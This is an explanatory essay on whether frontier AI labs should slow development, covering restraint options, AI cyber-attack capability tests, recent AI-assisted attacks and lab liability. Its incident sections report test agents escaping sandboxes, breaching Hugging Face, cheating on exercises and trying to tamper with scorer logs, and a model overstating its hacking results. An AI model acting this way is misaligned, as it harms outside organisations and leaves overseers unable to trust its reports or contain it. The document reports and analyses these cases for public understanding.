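# Should AI companies slow down? Voluntary restraint and the responsibility of frontier labs for dangerous capabilities

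## What would it mean for an AI company to slow down?

The debate over slowing AI development is about whether the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems should deliberately limit how fast those systems improve. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The labs discussed most often are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. For years, most of the people who wanted these companies to slow down worked outside them. In 2026 the companies' own leaders began to ask for a slowdown, after models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers.

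They did not all ask for the same thing, though, and the phrase "slow down" hides the differences. Knowing how a company makes a model and what it does with the model afterward makes those differences easier to see.

### How a frontier model is made and used

The first stage of training a model is pretraining. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and during pretraining a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of data. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. It is also the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Many proposals for restraint target pretraining, probably in part because a big run has a budget and a start date.

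After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not very useful for doing work, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. They give it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and score each attempt, often automatically, for example by checking whether the program now passes its tests. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to a high score more likely. After enough rounds, the model can carry out long tasks and use software tools to do them. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a model may learn to get a high score in some other way. This gap between the score and what developers want is a large part of the difficulty of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.

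The next stage is internal use. Before any customer sees a new model, the company's staff test it, write code with it and run experiments with it, including experiments that feed into the next model. The last stage is release, when the company either offers the model as an online service, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off, or publishes it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and nobody can recall. "Deployment" covers both internal use and release.

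A model can affect the outside world before its release, as the best-known incident of 2026 showed. During a security test that July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Standard pointed out in a September explainer that the agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on the products it sells, because the testers wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

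Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Whether it has begun depends on how strictly one defines the term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says that the fully autonomous version is not happening, but that its agents can finish some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and they are compatible if people still direct the work while models do a growing share of it.

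A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a company or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, and concluded in 2026 that its model Astra had crossed it.

### Four kinds of restraint

A company can hold back at any of the stages above:

1. It can decline to train a model at all. The clearest example is a demand rather than something a lab has done: a public statement of October 2025, to which this section returns, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.
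2. It can train the model later. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.
3. It can keep a finished model out of the work on its successor. Anthropic is trying a waiting period of 14 days after training, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research may go on, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, describes the rule.
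4. It can withhold the model, or some of its abilities, from customers. Amodei has said that Anthropic held its model Mythos back from February to June 2026.

A company can do one of these without the others. In the same autumn that Anthropic put off its pretraining run, it released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and then two more models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches notes. It did keep some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller research projects inside the company also continued, and Amodei admits that they will make up for part of the delay.

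A lab can just as easily seem to have stopped when it hasn't. Suppose it finishes a powerful model, keeps it from the public and uses it to develop the next one. Progress may even speed up, since the computers that would have served customers are free for research. Delaying release also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

Saying that a company is slowing down conveys very little until someone names the activity. Which activity should slow depends on the danger one fears. Someone who worries about criminals with a powerful hacking tool will care most about release. Someone who worries that models will improve each other faster than people can follow will care most about the rule about successors, and release will hardly matter to them.

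Business Standard also lists stronger security requirements and extra outside evaluations among the things that slowing down could mean. Strictly, these are conditions, and a condition slows a company only if the company cannot meet it quickly. A lab with a large enough safety team might satisfy every one and lose no time at all. (Supporters of such conditions would say that this is fine, and that safety was the point.)

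### Pacing and pausing

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training or release. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei insists on the distinction, writing in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

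In practice, pausing and pacing can overlap. Anthropic's six-week delay is a pause in one activity, and UA.News used the word "pause" in its headline. Anthropic presents it as pacing. Both descriptions are fair, because a short pause in one activity is a good way to pace the work as a whole.

An inspector can check whether a lab has paused its pretraining by seeing whether the run has started, but pacing is a claim about a rate, so checking it requires a measure of capability and a baseline to compare it with. The choice of baseline can change the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. A lab working at double its old speed could lose six weeks out of a year and still make roughly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.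 It would have slowed down relative to what it could have done, but not relative to the previous year. Whether that counts as pacing is debatable, and people on both sides of the debate tend to pick the baseline that suits them without mentioning it.

### How the demand moved inside the companies

The first request for AI companies to slow down that attracted wide attention was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared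 safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The Institute added that this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", so companies could keep improving and selling their existing systems.

The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signers included Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Few of the prominent signers worked at the labs that would have had to pause, although The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the signers. The labs did not pause, and no government required them to. In 2026, Amodei still thought the idea had "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them.

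In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public firmly supports it. The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would not affect existing models, but it has no end date, whereas the 2023 pause would have applied to the next generation of models and then expired. It would also ban what several labs openly say they are trying to build.

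Russell, who signed this statement too, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That seems a little generous, because a company that could not show scientific consensus and public support would be banned from going ahead. The statement also has no provision for who would decide whether either condition had been met.

Support was broader than for the 2023 letter. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. It reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015.

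On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, staff of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 within days, according to a count recorded by the programmer Simon Willison. The signers wrote that the labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

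The signers of that request wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, so the request includes none of the four kinds of restraint. Much of the public thought they were asking for more. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), left out the condition.

The letter had some support from management, so it was not quite a staff revolt. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers were a small share of all employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced a tally made on the day of publication that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's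 staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn, and some people who did not sign may not have seen the letter.

The signers also disagreed, in some cases about whether pacing is a good idea at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google considers it extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. His colleague Leo Gao, by contrast, described a "deadly race" and wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted even an indefinite ban on AI development to be available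 at short notice.

All of these people could sign the letter because it is vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" might refer to a model escaping from a test or to machines replacing humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but thought the signatures were worth it. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs expect automated research soon and are uneasy about it, but poor evidence that they would support any particular slowdown.

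In 2023 the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" the leading efforts might need to limit how fast they scaled up, and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI used the same phrase in July 2026 in its official reply to the employees' letter, which it endorsed, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

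Amodei's essay of 12 September said unconditionally that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each lab, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually among governments worldwide. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all said they agreed with the general direction. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, added an outline for legislation, along with Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence might become, UA.News reported. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before the second essay, and all of these executives have a great deal of money at stake when they talk about restraint.

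This raises the questions of whether AI companies should hold back, alone or together, and what they owe other people for what they have already built. The second question would remain even if every lab stopped training tomorrow, because models that can break into computer systems already exist, and their developers would still have to decide who may use them and whom to warn.

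## How dangerous are today's models as tools of computer attack?

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Researchers measure it by telling a model to attack a practice network. Other evidence comes from real attacks in which people used a model, and from incidents in which models attacked somebody without being told to. A model that does very well on a practice network might still be of little use to a criminal, who has to get around the model's safeguards and evade the target's defenders. Neither test scores nor crime reports can establish whether a model will attack without being asked.

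### Tests on practice networks

Some of the most informative public tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, often before their release. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced a year later, solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

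A real break-in takes many such steps in a row, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so anyone tracking progress by counting new models would have missed the improvement.

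The Last Ones was an easy target, though. Nobody was defending it, it lacked security software that companies often run, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

In the spring, it was reasonable to say that models had beaten only undefended networks. That became harder to say on 1 December, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and its machines run automated security software. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The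 biggest difference from The Last Ones is that AISI didn't deliberately build in a route for an attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

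The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. No security team was watching the network, and a capable one would have had a lot of time to notice an attack lasting 15 hours. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the runs are better evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network than of whether it can get in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

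AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, or a skilled person steering the model, might get better results. Probably the most worrying point is Haigh's remark that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real organisations' networks.

AISI has tried to measure how quickly this ability is growing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its puzzles, then works out the length of puzzle that a model can solve 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow about sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5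 then exceeded even the faster trend.

The precise numbers are uncertain. Only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solves all six every time, so they can't measure further improvement. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each puzzle, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the model could do. Still, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten professional security experts, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. This evidence makes a doubling time of years look very unlikely.

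### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI classifies its own models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical". The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models at most High. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not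 rule out Critical for Astra, and in September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

A company rating its own model has mixed motives, because a Critical rating makes the model sound impressive but also brings burdensome restrictions. AISI's later results support the rating. In Zero Energy, the Astra models received only a goal and worked out new techniques to reach it, which is close to the second condition, although in a simulation.

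The first condition has weaker support. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gave Astra tasks that involved attacking current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy tasks and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a model that fails at most medium tasks doesn't seem able to break into critical systems at will.

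Customers also do not get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI says the safeguarded Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. By those figures, about one attempt in twelve still works, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

### What attackers have done with AI

One of the best-documented cases is an early one that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It said that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to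 check what it told them.

Anthropic ran the service the hackers used, so it could see the model's actions in more detail than any victim could. Outsiders have to take its word for most of this, including the link to China.

With the attacks of autumn 2026 the problem is the reverse. The victims are public, and the role of AI is much less clear.

The attack on the European Commission has the strongest link to AI. The Commission detected it on 22 October and had to shut down several applications temporarily. It later called the attack "an AI generated cyber campaign", and the EU's security team, CERT-EU, reportedly caught the attackers using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). ARTEX is a freely available program in which a language model runs an attack largely by itself. Microsoft has since seen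 hackers linked to China and North Korea using it too.

Canada's government was more tentative, saying on 30 November that unauthorised activity in its networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools, as quoted in WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The attackers had breached a system for issuing export permits, which the government took offline and restored on 28 November. Officials did not name the attackers or say whether they had stolen anything.

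On the same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI tools for an attack that had disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. His government named no tool or method, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautioned that the government's assessment was not a completed forensic finding. The department paid benefits and pensions as normal and said it had no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost.

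Some attacks are attributed to AI on even less evidence. The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) lists the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among recent "AI-related" incidents, but only in passing. That mention is not enough to count the $6 billion as a loss caused by AI.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may be due to victims looking harder for signs of AI, especially as the NCSC published guidance on such attacks that month, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

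AI gave these attacks speed, persistence and low cost, according to the NCSC, as reported by IBTimes UK. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. This is quite different from what the Astra models did in Zero Energy, and it complicates the case for slowing the frontier labs. ARTEX relies on a language model, but the reporting doesn't establish that the attackers used one of the newest. If older or open-weight models were good enough, a slowdown at the frontier would not have prevented these attacks, though it might delay worse ones.

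### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the cases above, a person wanted to break in. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, each in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), but some got out and reached the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

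OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

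The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a good score, rather than what their developers wanted. According to the investigators, the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheating, in part by trying to tamper with its logs. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts said the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as quoted by Fortune (2026).

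These reports describe intrusion rather than destruction. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents also made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says that agents had been using a shared software store inside the company to message each other since May, and that in early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. OpenAI says an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the attack. Astra wasn't involved, and the attack happened before OpenAI had rated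 any model Critical.

Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed breaches of their own. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and that malicious software published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Even AISI, which exists to do this sort of testing carefully, reported in August that its agents had taken "sustained action against real people" beyond their task, and it repeated the phrase in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Not all of these were attacks, and faking a result is much less serious than breaking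 into a company.

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI had taken models trained to get high scores, reduced their safeguards and told them to practise hacking, so the attack is a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary products, such as office assistants, would behave this way. These conditions give less reassurance about the labs themselves, because labs have to run such tests to find out how dangerous their models are. Several developers then announced voluntary pauses.

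### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The skill used to find security flaws for an attack can also be used to find and fix them. Some of the clearest figures come from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which said in April 2026 that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 security flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22.

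Models can also write the fixes. In August 2025, DARPA, a research agency of the US military, finished a contest in which automated systems built on commercial language models found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied fixes for 11. Nobody knows how many of these flaws an attacker would otherwise have found and used.

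People who expect defenders to gain more point out that a software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Restricted release is meant to give software makers the best models first, so that they might remove most of the serious flaws before attackers have comparable models. OpenAI holds that capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It has a commercial interest in selling those models, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

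Pessimists reply that finding flaws was never the main difficulty. Somebody has to install the fixes, and energy companies and other critical services still run old systems that were never meant to be online. Many break-ins don't exploit a software flaw, so better code would not prevent them. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Haigh now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Plenty of organisations have ignored his advice for years, and he admits that most of it is old.

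Both sides are probably right about different targets. Mozilla has engineers who can fix hundreds of flaws in one release, while a small hospital with an unsupported records system may have nobody who can fix one. Attackers can now search the hospital's systems for weaknesses at very little cost. The outcome will depend a good deal on how long the defenders' head start lasts. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by six to ten months, and it has since measured a narrower gap. Defenders may therefore have only a few months between getting a new model and facing attackers who have downloaded something nearly as good.

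## When is a company responsible for harm its model makes possible?

If somebody uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, that person is to blame. Whether the company that trained the model shares the blame depends a good deal on how the attack happened. The attacker may be a customer who tricked the model into helping, or a thief who stole the model's weights and runs them on his own machines. Or there may be no human attacker, because the model broke in by itself during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

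"Responsible" also has two senses. A company can deserve blame for a harm, or it can have to pay for it. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that the two don't always go together. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness, and an owner for a dog's bite, without having personally caused the harm. So a lab might owe a victim money even if nobody there did anything wrong.

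### What blame usually requires

A company is usually to blame for harm only if it contributed to the harm, could have foreseen harm of that kind, and had enough control to prevent it. It must also lack a good excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that was not its own fault. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the details of these conditions.

The usual legal test of contribution is whether the harm would have happened anyway. This test gives odd results when either of two causes alone would have been enough to produce the harm. If two hunters each fire a fatal shot at a man at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Many theorists therefore count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, which makes both hunters' shots causes.

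This matters for AI because a hacker often has several models to choose from. Suppose he uses Claude, when a competitor's model would have done just as well. Anthropic cannot escape by pointing at the competitor, any more than a man who shoots somebody can escape because the victim had already swallowed a slow poison. (Whether a company may build a dangerous model because a rival would build it anyway is a separate matter.)

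Contribution is easy to establish, though, and responsibility depends mostly on the other three conditions. Honoré gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child born as a result grows up and murders someone, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

### When a customer misuses the model

The company's best defence in this case is the old one that somebody else chose to do the harm. Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* describes two arguments that recur in such lawsuits: that nobody has a general duty to protect other people, and that a criminal's act comes between the defendant's carelessness and the injury.

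H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the second argument its classic form in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Michael Moore's current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Causation in the Law*, sets out their view in three steps. First, a cause must be something without which the harm would not have happened. Second, most such things are only background, like the oxygen in a burning room, and only free, informed human acts and abnormal coincidences count as causes. Third, an earlier act stops counting as a cause if another such act or coincidence comes between it and the harm.

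Moore illustrates this with a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger then relights it because he would enjoy seeing an explosion. Although the first man acted wickedly, under the standard doctrine he did not legally cause the guard's death.

On Hart and Honoré's view, a later act breaks the causal chain only if the later actor is a responsible person acting without coercion, has a motive that did not come from the earlier party and, in most cases, intends the harm. The hackers who used Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025 seem to meet every condition. On this view, Anthropic supplied part of the background to their spying but did not cause it.

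Honoré draws the line here because he thinks people need some achievements and failures to be their own. Without that line, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, her teachers and whoever paid the fees. Ordinary people seem to think this way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for the theory's main principles in experimental psychology. This evidence is about how people pick out causes, and it doesn't establish that courts should assign liability the same way. Critics whom Honoré cites object that the best explanation of a harm need not identify who should bear its cost.

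The defence is much weaker when the misuse is foreseeable. In another of Honoré's examples, a man wrongly blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the man who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by. But if the canal were notorious for people throwing walkers into it, being thrown in would be one of the dangers that made it wrong to block the path.

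Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, a third person's act, even a crime, does not free a party from liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the party's conduct careless. The Supreme Court of California has applied this rule.

Labs build filters against hacking requests because they expect some customers to make them. OpenAI publishes how often Astra refuses such requests, so it could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen someone tricking the model. But foreseeing misuse doesn't prove that a company was careless. If its filter was as good as anyone could reasonably expect and a determined hacker got round it, only the hacker is to blame. If the company skipped an obvious check, both are to blame, and the company's carelessness doesn't make the hacker any less guilty.

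### Lockpicks, rifles and models

Toolmakers have long had a good defense against blame for crimes committed with their tools. Most people who buy lockpicks are locksmiths and hobbyists, and the maker cannot know which customer is a burglar. If he had to pay for every burglary committed with his lockpicks, he would stop making them, and honest people who had locked themselves out would be worse off. A similar defense applies to rifles, which hunters and murderers use in the same way, and to AI models.

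The resemblance is particularly close for cyberattacks, because lawful and unlawful uses can begin with the same request. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the method was to ask Fable to fix some code. Fable found and repaired the flaws, and anyone reading the repairs could work out how to attack the original program. Mowshowitz thinks no developer can prevent this without making the model bad at programming. He is probably right that no filter can cleanly separate the lawful requests from the unlawful ones, though a filter can still stop cruder requests.

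But the same episode shows that the analogy fails in one respect. The order that arrived on a Friday afternoon shut both models down, whereas a rifle maker could not have disabled every rifle it had sold.

A company that offers a model online keeps this kind of control over every customer, and it can also refuse individual requests. It supplies more than a tool, because the model can carry out the task itself. By Anthropic's account, Claude did most of the work in the 2025 campaign. The company might be better compared to a locksmith who goes to a house and opens the door himself. People expect him to wonder whether the customer lives there, and they would expect much more of him if he had opened thirty doors for the same customer that week.

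A company has limited control over how people use its model. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, and close monitoring intrudes on the privacy of customers who have done nothing wrong. The company's responsibility should reflect the control it can reasonably exercise, which is far from complete but still much more than a lockpick maker has.

An open-weight model is more like a rifle, since its developer cannot monitor or recall it. But the developer had complete control until publication, so its responsibility lies in the decision to publish. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil writes that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model Llama 4 to build a biological weapon. He does not think Meta could plausibly be liable if Chinese labs learned from Llama 4, their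 progress pushed OpenAI to hurry, and OpenAI then released something harmful, though Meta would have contributed remotely to that harm.

### When a thief takes the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes this control. He can run the model without its filters, or train it further until it stops refusing, and the company cannot cut him off. The harm also depends on two crimes, the theft and the attack, which would seem to make the company a more distant cause of it.

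Courts have not always accepted that reasoning. *Ostergard v. Frisch*, an American case, quotes an earlier decision about a railway switchman who left a switch unlocked. A trespasser opened it and caused a collision. The court said that the trespasser's wrong did not excuse the railway from responsibility to an injured passenger if the railway had given him the opportunity by failing to take a precaution that ordinary foresight would have suggested. A lab that left its weights poorly protected would be in a similar position. One important difference is that the railway owed its passengers special care, while the lab may never have dealt with the people the thief attacks.

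Every lab can foresee that someone may try to steal its model weights. Anthropic gave stronger protection for its weights as one reason for postponing its next pretraining run, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It is less clear that labs can prevent theft. Weil, who generally favours making labs pay for harm, accepts that they may be unable to keep out a determined government's hackers.

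Being unable to prevent a harm is normally a strong excuse, but it is weaker when a company chose to build the model it could not guard. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger in his garden can't defend himself by saying that nobody sells a strong enough cage, because he didn't have to keep a tiger.

### Does responsibility begin before release?

The tiger example suggests that a company takes on some responsibility by creating a dangerous capability, even if it never releases the model. Biologists have argued about this for much longer than AI researchers have. *Dual-use decision making* recounts how, in 2001, Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse they gave it to. The work might have helped control plagues of rodents. But mousepox is closely related to smallpox, and the method might have helped someone make a deadlier human virus.

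This is a dual-use problem, in which the same work can serve good and bad ends. The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid gave a much-quoted account of it in 2007. In the passage that *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reproduces, they say that the researcher faces a dilemma because other people might use the published work or steal the dangerous organisms. Theft is a danger even if the researcher publishes nothing.

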